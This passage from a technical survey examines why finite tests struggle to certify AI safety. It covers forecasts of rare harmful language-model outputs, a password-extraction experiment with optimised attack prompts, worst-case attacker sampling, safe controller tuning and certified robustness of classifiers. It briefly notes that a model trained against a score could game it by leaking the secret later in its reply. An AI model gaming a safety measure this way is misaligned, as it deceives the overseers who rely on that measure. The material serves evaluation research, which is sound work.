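forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − missed-component term + remainder

The rank term is noise that arises because the method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,001 score, when by chance it may be a one-in-300 or a one-in-5,000 score. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor. With 44 tests and 891 prompts in deployment, it is typically as large as the change in score when prompts become 25 times rarer.

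The noise also makes the forecast too high on average. At those sizes, the average forecast is what one would expect from a deployment 2.7 times as large. This helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. A perfect forecast of the level that one prompt in n exceeds would be too low about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n prompts exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

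An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, described this bias as favourable to safety. The later version warns against relying on the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail and the numbers of prompts.

The curvature term arises when the tail isn't straight. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than the line and too high if they level off. For the remainder to be negligible, the tail must be smooth, meaning that its relative curvature, q″(y)/q′(y), approaches zero as y grows. Here q(y) is the score that one prompt in e^y exceeds, and the ratio is the proportion by which the slope changes each time prompts become about 2.7 times rarer. If the ratio approaches zero, any stretch of fixed length looks straighter the further out in the tail it lies.

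| Distribution of the scores | Relative curvature at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0 |
| Bell curve | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Standard log-normal | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Pareto with exponent 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Uniform between two limits | −1 | −1 |

The condition fails for Pareto distributions, whose tails fall as a power of the score, and for distributions with a fixed maximum. In both cases the remainder stays about as large as the noise however many prompts the developer tests. Log-normal scores satisfy the condition in the limit of infinitely many prompts, but the curvature falls only from 0.21 to 0.14 between a thousand prompts and a billion, so this gives little assurance at practical test sizes.

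### A kind of prompt that the test misses

A smooth curve poorly describes prompts that come in distinct kinds. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that makes the model answer harmfully 95% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or 90%, chance of containing no such prompt. In 100,000 deployment prompts, the trick should appear about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is one in 22,000.

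When the test misses the trick, all ten of the highest scores come from ordinary prompts. In the worked example, the forecast for the worst prompt is still 18%, although the true figure is at least 95%. The expected number of harmful answers is about 11 instead of 1.5. A different tail model can't reliably correct this, because the scores contain no information about the trick.

| Frequency of the kind of prompt | Absent from 1,000 tests | Present in 100,000 uses | Both |
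|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost 100% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 10% | 10% |

The developer needs 29,956 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one prompt that uses the trick, which is the same number of clean trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. Extrapolation therefore saves tests only if rare prompts follow the same pattern as common ones.

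Anthropic compares the method to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from readings at shallow depths. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above that layer would not show the drop.

Forecasts can also be too low on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each one by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst message was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although the deployment set was only eight times larger than the test set. For several other scores from WildChat, including the length of the answer, the forecast was too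 high on average, so a tester can't assume that the error will be in a particular direction.

Matching the test prompts to real use in most respects is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be nearly identical by common statistical measures while their one-in-n scores are arbitrarily far apart, if n is large enough. The distributions may differ only in how often a rare kind of prompt appears.

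### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast works. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test scores, measure how far the highest deployment scores are from it, and adjust the model to reduce the gap.

A model can also reduce the forecast error by becoming more dangerous. In a trial with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers therefore block adjustments that would raise a score. A score can still rise as a side effect of other adjustments, because all the scores depend on the same model, so the researchers also measure the risk directly.

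The first of their two main experiments is a password game. A small Qwen model receives a secret word and instructions never to reveal it, and each prompt is an attempt to extract it. About one prompt in 300 contains text that an automatic search has optimised for this purpose. A test set of 44 prompts usually has none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually has at least one. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and measured the forecasts on seven others.

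In the second experiment, an agent must cross a grid of 64 squares to reach a goal. About one layout in 650 is full of traps. Most test sets of 96 layouts therefore have no traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 has about three trap-filled layouts. The score is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible route.

The table gives the factor by which each method reduced the squared error in forecasting the worst case. "Correction" means adjusting the forecast with a formula fitted to the training examples. "Direct training" means training the model for safety in the password game and for reward on the grid.

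| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training with correction | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecast training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecast training with correction | about 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold difference in squared error is about an eightfold difference in the error itself. In the password game, forecast training and direct training both reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 powers of ten. After a reduction that large, the forecast hardly matters for safety. But forecast training did less damage to ordinary use. Its models answered at least 14 of 16 everyday prompts normally, compared with at most nine after direct training. On the grid, forecast training had no advantage in accuracy until the researchers added the correction.

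Another version changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat messages, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages kept out of training.

Training against a score can make it a worse measure of safety. The password score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later. The researchers checked for later leaks by sampling 8,064 longer replies from larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first word. The trained models never leaked it.

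The more serious limit is that the training data contained the rare prompts and layouts. A developer who already has examples of a dangerous kind of prompt can add them to the test. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small test sets, such as one for each new group of tasks. They have not shown that it helps with kinds of attack missing from the training data.

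### Repeated attempts at the same prompts

An attacker can also try the same prompts many times. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the share of a set of prompts that will succeed at least once in k attempts each. Researchers commonly measure this share for small values of k, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, and extend it to larger values. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points used to fit the line come from the same answers, so they are not independent, and that some are more precise than others. A power law may also hold only for values of k larger than those measured, in which case the line extends an early trend that does not last.

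Their alternative assumes that the success probabilities of the prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given its probability p, each prompt has a binomial number of successes, so the model is called beta-binomial. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts most likely, and then average over the distribution:

share that succeeds within k attempts = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

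With α = 0.5 and β = 50, the average success probability is about 1%. The formula predicts that 42% of prompts will succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and 93% in 10,000. If every prompt had a success probability of exactly 1%, the share would be 63% after 100 attempts. The difference comes from prompts that almost never succeed, which determine the forecast when the number of attempts is large. Kazdan and colleagues therefore recommend using more of the samples on the hardest prompts.

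Each forecast used only 10,000 answers in total, while the measured curves used 10,000 answers per prompt. The beta-binomial forecasts were much closer to those curves than the forecasts of earlier methods. Other researchers have since adopted the beta-binomial model. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) applies it to attackers who keep drawing new versions of a prompt, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses it to predict repeated success by models that reason within a limited number of tokens.

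The beta-binomial model assumes that each attempt on a prompt succeeds independently with the same probability, which excludes attackers who learn from the model's replies. It also gives every prompt some chance of success, so it predicts that all of them will succeed eventually, even if some never would.

In the worked example, a beta distribution that matches the two levels from the test puts the level that one prompt in 100,000 exceeds at 0.9%, a twentieth of the 18% that the straight line gives. Kazdan and colleagues did not design the beta distribution for forecasting the worst prompt.

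### A forecast and a bound from the same tests

The 1,000 tests in the worked example also support a bound that makes no assumption about the tail. If more than 0.3% of prompts had a higher elicitation probability than any tested prompt, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of prompts are worse than the worst one tested. This bound holds even when one prompt in 10,000 uses the trick, provided the tests and real use have the same distribution. But it allows up to 300 worse prompts in 100,000 uses and doesn't limit how much worse they are.

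A forecast estimates how much worse the worst prompts in deployment will be than those in testing, and it can distinguish between models that have the same bound on their failure rate. Suppose two models have no failures in 1,000 tests, but the highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000 for the first and one in a trillion for the second. The bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for both, but the forecast risk would normally be higher for the first. Jones and colleagues tested such comparisons by forecasting which of two Claude models would write the more effective attack for a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during deployment, so that a developer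 can see the risk rising before a failure occurs.

However, the forecast has no stated error probability. Angell and colleagues address part of this problem with extreme value theory. They calculate the chance that the worst of n prompts exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − F(τ)^n, where F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below τ. In the worked example, the limit rises from 18% to 49% if the worst of 100,000 prompts is to exceed it only 5% of the time. This allows for luck in which prompts arrive, but not for an error in the line. Angell and colleagues tested their approach on their reworded harmful requests, using 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment, so they extrapolated to a set only 2.3 times as large. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made. A margin that also covered the choice of tail would have to be wide, since the four tails in the example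 give results from 1.6% to 90%.

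## Certifying learned controllers by assuming smoothness

Engineers certifying a controller, the program that turns a machine's sensor readings into motor commands, often assume that its behaviour is smooth, meaning that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. They use this assumption to cover the gaps between tests, much as forecasts of rare prompts depend on a tail keeping its shape beyond the tests. An engineer who knows how smooth a learned controller is can use a finite number of tests to show that it is safe for every input. Without that knowledge, no number of random tests can show this.

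### Covering every input with a grid

Suppose each test measures a safety margin, such as a robot arm's distance from a person minus the required minimum. A negative margin is a failure. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If L is 1 for the margin, two inputs 0.1 apart have margins that differ by at most 0.1. A measured margin of 0.1 therefore shows that every input within 0.1 of the tested one is safe. In general, a measured margin of m shows that every input within m/L of the tested one is safe.

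Suppose each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the distance between two inputs is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. If the engineer tests every combination of the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, no input is more than 0.1 from a test. The controller is then safe everywhere if all 5^d tests show a margin of at least 0.1.

| Numbers in each input | Grid tests if L is 1 | Grid tests if L is 2 | Clean random tests for a 1% bound |
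|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 | 299 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1 million | 299 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 100 quintillion | 299 |

At a thousand tests a second, 95 trillion tests would take about 3,000 years. Random testing doesn't need more tests as the dimension grows, but it bounds only the average failure rate. With 20 numbers, an unsafe region that fills 1% of the cube could be a block covering 79% of each number's range. A block the size of one grid cell is far smaller, and a tester would need about 286 trillion random tests for a 95% chance of hitting it.

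In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) conclude that proofs covering every scenario are impractical for machines such as driverless cars and household robots, because the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables. They recommend instead proving that the failure rate is below a fixed threshold. Such a proof again depends on how well the test distribution matches real use.

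Random tests can also cover every input if the engineer knows L. When the input is two numbers and L is 1, the engineer can divide the square into 100 small squares with sides of 0.1. A test anywhere in a small square covers all of it. With 757 random tests, there is at least a 95% chance that every small square contains a test, so that every input is covered. A grid of 25 tests would cover every input with certainty.

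### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Tuning a controller on a real machine is harder because the tests can do damage. In 2015, Sui and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this problem called SafeOpt, which looks for the best settings while trying never to test one whose performance is below a safety threshold, h. The user has to supply at least one safe setting to start from.

SafeOpt models the unknown performance function f as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points jointly follow a bell curve. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the values at two settings are related, and its length scale determines how quickly that relationship fades with distance. After each trial, the model gives every setting x an estimated performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is smaller near tested settings. The confidence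 band runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), where β sets its width.

The algorithm uses the lower edge of the band, ℓ(x), to enlarge the set of settings it considers safe. A new setting x′ joins the set if some setting x already in it satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

If h is 0, L is 2 and the lower edge at x is 0.5, every setting within 0.25 of x joins the safe set. SafeOpt then considers the safe settings that could be the best and those whose test could enlarge the safe set. It tests the one with the widest band, updates the model and repeats.

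The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting. It holds if L is correct and the band contains the true function at every setting and every step. One formula for a sufficient width is

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln[det(I + K/λ)/δ])

Here R limits the size of the measurement noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of kernel values for all pairs of tested settings. B is an upper bound on the norm of f. The norm measures how hard it is to build f from bumps shaped like the kernel. For a kernel whose bumps have height 1, a single bump scaled to height 3 has norm 3, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of about 4.2. Narrow features raise the norm much more. If the kernel is a bell curve, a bell-shaped spike less than about 0.7 times as wide as the kernel has no finite norm. Assuming a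 value for B therefore means assuming that f is smooth.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, tested a modified SafeOpt on a small four-rotor drone. The algorithm tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and speed, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have made it crash. Each trial was a five-second flight in which the drone had to move one metre. Starting from a poor but stable setting, the algorithm found a fast, smooth response in 30 trials, and no trial fell below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a setting that makes the drone unstable.

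The experiment shows that the method can be practical, but it gives little support to the guarantee. The guarantee applies to whole tuning runs, and one clean run can only bound the failure rate below 95%. The researchers also set β to 2 instead of calculating it, and replaced the rule containing L with one that uses only the band, because they regarded L as another parameter to tune. They chose a short length scale to be cautious, which is sensible but doesn't establish that the band contained the true function.

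### Why the norm bound is rarely known

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) finds that most applications set β to a fixed value such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee even if the resulting behaviour is cautious. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With β at 2, the band failed to contain the whole function 27% of the time.

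They then ran versions of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. When they calculated β from a norm bound, they allowed a 1% chance of an unsafe test.

| Version | Runs that could not start | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| Norm bound of 2.5, too low | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
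| Norm bound of 10, correct | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Norm bound of 20, too high | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Lipschitz bound only | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The bound of 2.5 looks acceptable on average, but the 1% limit is meant to hold for each function. An engineer has only one machine, which may not be average. Overestimating the norm is safe, but it widens the band so much that the algorithm often can't find anything else to test. Even the correct norm doesn't ensure safety if the kernel is wrong. Unsafe tests reappeared when the researchers made the kernel's length scale four times too long.

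An engineer therefore needs a bound on the norm that is valid but not too high. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into such a bound. Some formulas express the norm as a limit over ever more points, and others as a kind of energy that penalises rapid oscillation. These help mathematicians understand the norm, but an engineer can't use them to judge whether 10 is a cautious bound for a particular drone. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice if their safety depends on a norm bound.

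The alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, called LoSBO, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It requires a Lipschitz bound L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a value y at setting x, it adds x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and performance at x′ can be lower than that at x by at most L times the distance between them. With y at 0.5, E at 0.1, h at 0 and L at 2, every setting within 0.2 of x is safe. If L and E are correct, this holds with certainty instead of with high probability. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test next, so the user can adjust β without affecting safety. There is no proof that the algorithm will find the best safe setting, but it performed best in the experiments.

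However, the researchers obtained L for those experiments by evaluating each artificial function on a fine grid, finding the steepest slope and adding 10%. Nobody can do that with a real machine before the first safe test. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating the norm. That is fair if both have to come from data, but an engineer may be able to say from experience or physics how quickly braking distance can change with a setting. No comparable experience exists for the norm. The 2026 review calls finding a valid L "not trivial" and suggests sensitivity analysis or simulation. If L comes from simulation, its validity depends partly on the simulator's accuracy.

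### Barrier certificates learned from samples

SafeOpt uses a single performance score for each setting, whereas a barrier certificate depends on the machine's state, such as its position and speed, as it moves. The certificate is a function B that is low at every state where the machine can start, high at every unsafe state, and can rise only slowly as the machine moves. Suppose B is at most 0 at the start, at least 1 at unsafe states, and rises by no more than 0.01 per step. After T steps B is at most 0.01T, so the machine can't reach an unsafe state in fewer than 100 steps.

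Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, extend this to machines subject to random disturbances. Their B is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and at least λ at unsafe states, and rises by at most c per step on average. Then

P(no unsafe state within H steps) ≥ 1 − (1 + cH)/λ

If c is 0.01 and H is 100, the average of B never exceeds 2. If λ is 200, the probability that B reaches λ is at most 1%, so the machine stays safe with at least 99% probability.

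Checking the limit on how fast B rises normally requires equations for the machine's motion. Without them, an engineer can start the machine in many sampled states, record each next state, and have a computer choose the coefficients of B so that the conditions hold at every sample. Salamati and colleagues also repeat the step from each sampled state to estimate the average rise, and add an allowance for the error in that estimate.

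If the engineer draws the states at random, the binomial formula limits the share of states where the conditions fail. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives the general result for problems of a suitable (convex) form. If the computer chose v + 1 numbers to fit N samples, the engineer can be 95% confident that the share is at most ε when

Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ 0.05, summed over i from 0 to v

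With ε at 1% and four numbers to choose, this takes 773 samples, as many as a pass-or-fail test that allows three failures. The extra samples are needed because the certificate is fitted to the same data that support it. But the 1% limits the share of states where B rises too fast, not the share of journeys that pass through them. If every journey passes through those states, the machine could be unsafe every time.

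Assuming smoothness extends the condition from the samples to all the states between them. Suppose the permitted rise in B is 0.01 and B didn't rise at any sampled state. The engineer chose B and can calculate its Lipschitz constant, say 2. If the machine can magnify the distance between two states by a factor of up to 4 in one step, the rise in B has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 × 4 + 2, or 10. Every state must then be within 0.01 / 10, or 0.001, of a sample, which takes 500 values of each variable. That is 250,000 samples for two variables and about 16 quadrillion for six.

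The factor of 4 describes the unknown machine, so the engineer can't calculate it from B. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (2024) points out that the constant may be unavailable for an unknown system and must then come from the data.

### Why tests cannot confirm smoothness

A finite set of tests can show that a proposed Lipschitz constant L is too low, but not that it is high enough. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their margins differ by 0.3, L must be at least 3. Now suppose a controller has one input, and its margin is 0.3 when that input is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A constant margin of 0.3 fits these results, but so does a margin that is 0.3 everywhere except in a notch 0.02 wide, where it falls to −0.2 at an input of 0.2. The sides of the notch have a slope of 50, so L would have to be at least 50.

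Adding a safety factor to the steepest observed slope doesn't help here, because that slope is zero. More tests can still miss the notch if it is narrower, and therefore steeper. If 299 random pairs of nearby points all show slopes below 1, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of such pairs are steeper, but the covering argument needs every pair to satisfy the limit. Fiedler and colleagues also stress that, when an engineer tunes a dangerous machine, the tests used to estimate L must themselves be safe, before there is any estimate to guide them.

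An assumption about how fast the slope can change would let the engineer bound the slope from tests, but the tests can't confirm that assumption either. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) similarly estimate the norm from tests by assuming more smoothness. They compute the function of smallest norm that passes through all the measured points. Its norm is never higher than the true one, and it rises as they add points. They fit a curve to this rise and extrapolate it to a gap of zero between points. Their theory justifies the shape of the curve if the function is smoother than SafeOpt requires and the engineer can measure it safely and without noise. The method suits an engineer who is replacing a slow controller with a faster copy, since the slow one can run on a computer as often as necessary. But the theory describes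 what happens as the gaps become very small, so a notch narrower than the present gaps would not show up in the fitted curve.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that no control policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics, and its own method assumes a known norm bound. It matters whether the engineer has a reason for such an assumption that doesn't come from the tests.

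### Contact, thresholds and programs

The assumption is probably false for many systems, such as those that involve physical contact. If two rigid balls are dropped from about one metre, one of them a millimetre higher than the other, each hits the ground at about 4.4 metres per second and bounces up at 3.5 if it keeps 80% of its speed. For a moment, the lower ball is rising while the other is still falling, so their velocities differ by about 8 metres per second. This happens however small the height difference is, though more briefly, so no finite Lipschitz constant applies. Real balls deform, which makes the constant finite but very large. A walking robot has the same problem when a small difference in its position determines whether its foot catches the edge of a step or just misses it.

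Crashes cause a related problem in controller tuning. A trial that the operator has to abort may produce no performance score, so engineers often enter a fixed penalty instead. This creates a sudden jump in a function that the Gaussian process models as smooth. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, designing a score that stays smooth at the border between completed and aborted trials can take substantial expertise.

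Programmers deliberately build jumps into software. A car programmed to brake when an obstacle is less than 10 metres away brakes at 9.999 metres but not at 10.001. A 16-bit counter that reaches 32,767 can go to −32,768 at the next count. Littlewood and Strigini's contrast between a loaded beam and a program depends on such jumps.

A program can also behave well for any length of time and then fail. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and checks whether each is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that isn't, it performs a forbidden action. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which the paper treats as an open problem. It passed tests of 10, 100 and so on up to a million steps, and other searches have found no exception below 4 × 10^18. None of this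 shows that the program is safe, because one even number being the sum of two primes doesn't imply that the next one is. A comparison program that looked for a square of at least one million failed at step 1,001, so it would have passed a test of 1,000 steps.

Pérez-Acle proves that although running an unsafe program for long enough will always expose it, no method based on finite, checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. A tester can check whether a program is safe up to a time limit by running it for the full time, but any checker that is always right will take about that long on some program.

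These are worst cases. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test missed none. Most random programs that misbehave do so early. This is encouraging about accidental faults in short programs, but not about programs deliberately written to misbehave later.

### Language models

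Text has no natural small step, because even replacing, adding or removing one token can reverse a prompt's meaning, as adding "not" often does. An engineer can still define distance as the number of changed tokens. But if one change can raise the probability of a harmful answer from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz constant is 1 per token. Any safety margin below 1 then certifies only the tested prompt, because it covers a distance of less than one token.

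Testing the neighbouring prompts directly is possible only very close to the original. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million variants that differ in one token and 12 trillion that differ in two.

Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, which can change by small amounts. Even there, the standard attention layer, which lets each token draw information from the others, has no global Lipschitz constant. A version with one number per token shows why. To update a token, the layer multiplies its number by each token's number, converts the products into weights with an exponential function, and takes the weighted average of all the numbers. If the three tokens in a text have the values 0, a and −a, a small change in the first is magnified by

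(1 + 2a²)/3

This is 67 when a is 10 and about 6,667 when a is 100, and it grows without limit. Many models rescale the numbers before each attention layer, which keeps them within a fixed range and gives the layer a finite constant. But the bounds for successive layers multiply. If each of 40 layers can double a distance, the bound for the whole network is about 1.1 trillion, and a margin of 0.1 covers a distance of about 10⁻¹³. The true constant may be far lower, but we can't tell that from multiplying the layers' bounds.

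Converting probabilities to text adds another jump. At temperature zero, a change from 50.1% to 49.9% in one token's probability can make the software pick a different token, and the rest of the answer may then differ completely. Random sampling avoids this jump because the probability of each answer changes gradually with the token probabilities.

### Local and piecewise smoothness

A defender of these methods can reply that they don't need one constant for all inputs. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* notes that if a function is smooth near every point of a closed and bounded region, a single finite constant exists for the whole region. Attention with bounded inputs satisfies this condition. However, the engineer needs the constant's value to space the tests, and knowing that the constant exists doesn't provide it.

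The condition can also be weaker than a Lipschitz bound. Fiedler and colleagues show that their proof works with any known, continuous limit on how far performance can fall over a given distance, if the limit shrinks to zero with the distance. For example, performance might fall by up to the square root of the distance, which allows an infinitely steep slope at a point. A margin of 0.1 then covers a distance of only 0.01, so the grid needs 50 values per number instead of 5. For six numbers, that means about 16 billion tests instead of 15,625.

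If the behaviour has genuine jumps, the engineer can divide the inputs into regions where it is smooth and cover each one separately. This requires knowing every boundary and a valid constant for each region. For the braking rule, the engineer can read the boundary, 10 metres, in the code. If measurement error blurs the boundary, the engineer can test both behaviours in the strip around it. In high dimensions, even a known boundary can require a very large number of tests. In the grid for 20 numbers, a threshold on one of them can cut through a fifth of the cells, about 19 trillion. Tests can miss an unknown boundary just as they can miss the notch.

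The necessary knowledge therefore has to come from somewhere other than the test results, and physics can supply some of it. A vehicle whose brakes and motor can't change its speed by more than 5 metres per second each second can't change speed by more than 0.1 metres per second in a fiftieth of a second, unless it hits something. Some systems have other structure that serves the same purpose. If more braking force always shortens the stopping distance, then the stopping distance at any setting between two tested settings lies between the two measured distances, and no Lipschitz constant is needed.

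The developer of a neural network can calculate a valid constant from its weights, though the constant may be too large to be useful. The developer can also build smoothness into the system by limiting the weights during training, or by adding random noise to the inputs and averaging the outputs. The constant then follows from the design. For a robot, however, the constant covers only the controller, so the engineer still has to know how the rest of the machine and its surroundings respond.

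## Changing image classifiers and chatbots so that they can be certified

An engineer who can't establish how smooth a system is can sometimes replace it with one whose smoothness follows from its design. This approach is most developed for image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can usually change such a network's answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Developers have trained many networks to resist these attacks, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them.

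### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing runs the original classifier on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added to every pixel, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Others had already proved guarantees for this kind of vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the strongest guarantee that the vote alone can support.

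Suppose there are two classes and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer. No change to the picture can alter the result of the vote if its length is less than

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50% and 2 for 97.7%, so with σ at 0.25, a vote of 97.7% gives a radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

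The proof uses the least robust classifier that could have produced the same vote. This classifier divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. With a vote of 97.7%, the boundary lies two standard deviations from the original picture. A change of length d moves the noisy copies d/σ standard deviations towards the boundary, so the winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share. The share reaches one half when d equals the radius.

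The proof holds for any original network, however erratic. Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so the voting system's Lipschitz constant is known without estimating it from tests.

### How many noisy copies a radius takes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then used the exact binomial method on 100,000 fresh copies to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's share, which avoids the bias of picking the winner and measuring its share on the same copies. They counted all the other classes as a single rival, so the two-class formula also works for a thousand classes.

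If all 100,000 copies get the same answer and the permitted error probability is 0.001, the lower bound is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, and so radius ≈ 3.81σ

The radius grows very slowly as the number of copies increases. The times in the table are based on the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, 110 seconds for 100,000 copies.

| Copies, all with the same answer | Radius | Radius if σ is 0.25 | Time per picture |
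|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1 second |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 11 seconds |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 18 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ | 1.21 | 3 hours |

Using a hundred times as many copies as in the original experiments would extend the radius by only 27%. Disagreement among the copies affects the radius more. The radius is 2.29σ if 99% of 100,000 copies agree, but only 0.83σ if 80% do.

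An operator who needs quick answers can take the vote over fewer copies of the picture and have the software abstain when the result is close. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the software abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can still change a picture so that the vote is nearly even and the software usually abstains. The certificate guarantees that such a change can't alter the winner of the full vote, but not that a small sample will produce an answer.

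### Results on ImageNet

The standard test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated one. The original method had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5.

The largest improvement came from cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier without retraining either. *DensePure* (2022) cleans each copy several times and takes a vote among the results. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues instead trained a single network to recognise noisy images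 directly.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | *DensePure* | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 77.8% | 64.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 32.6% |

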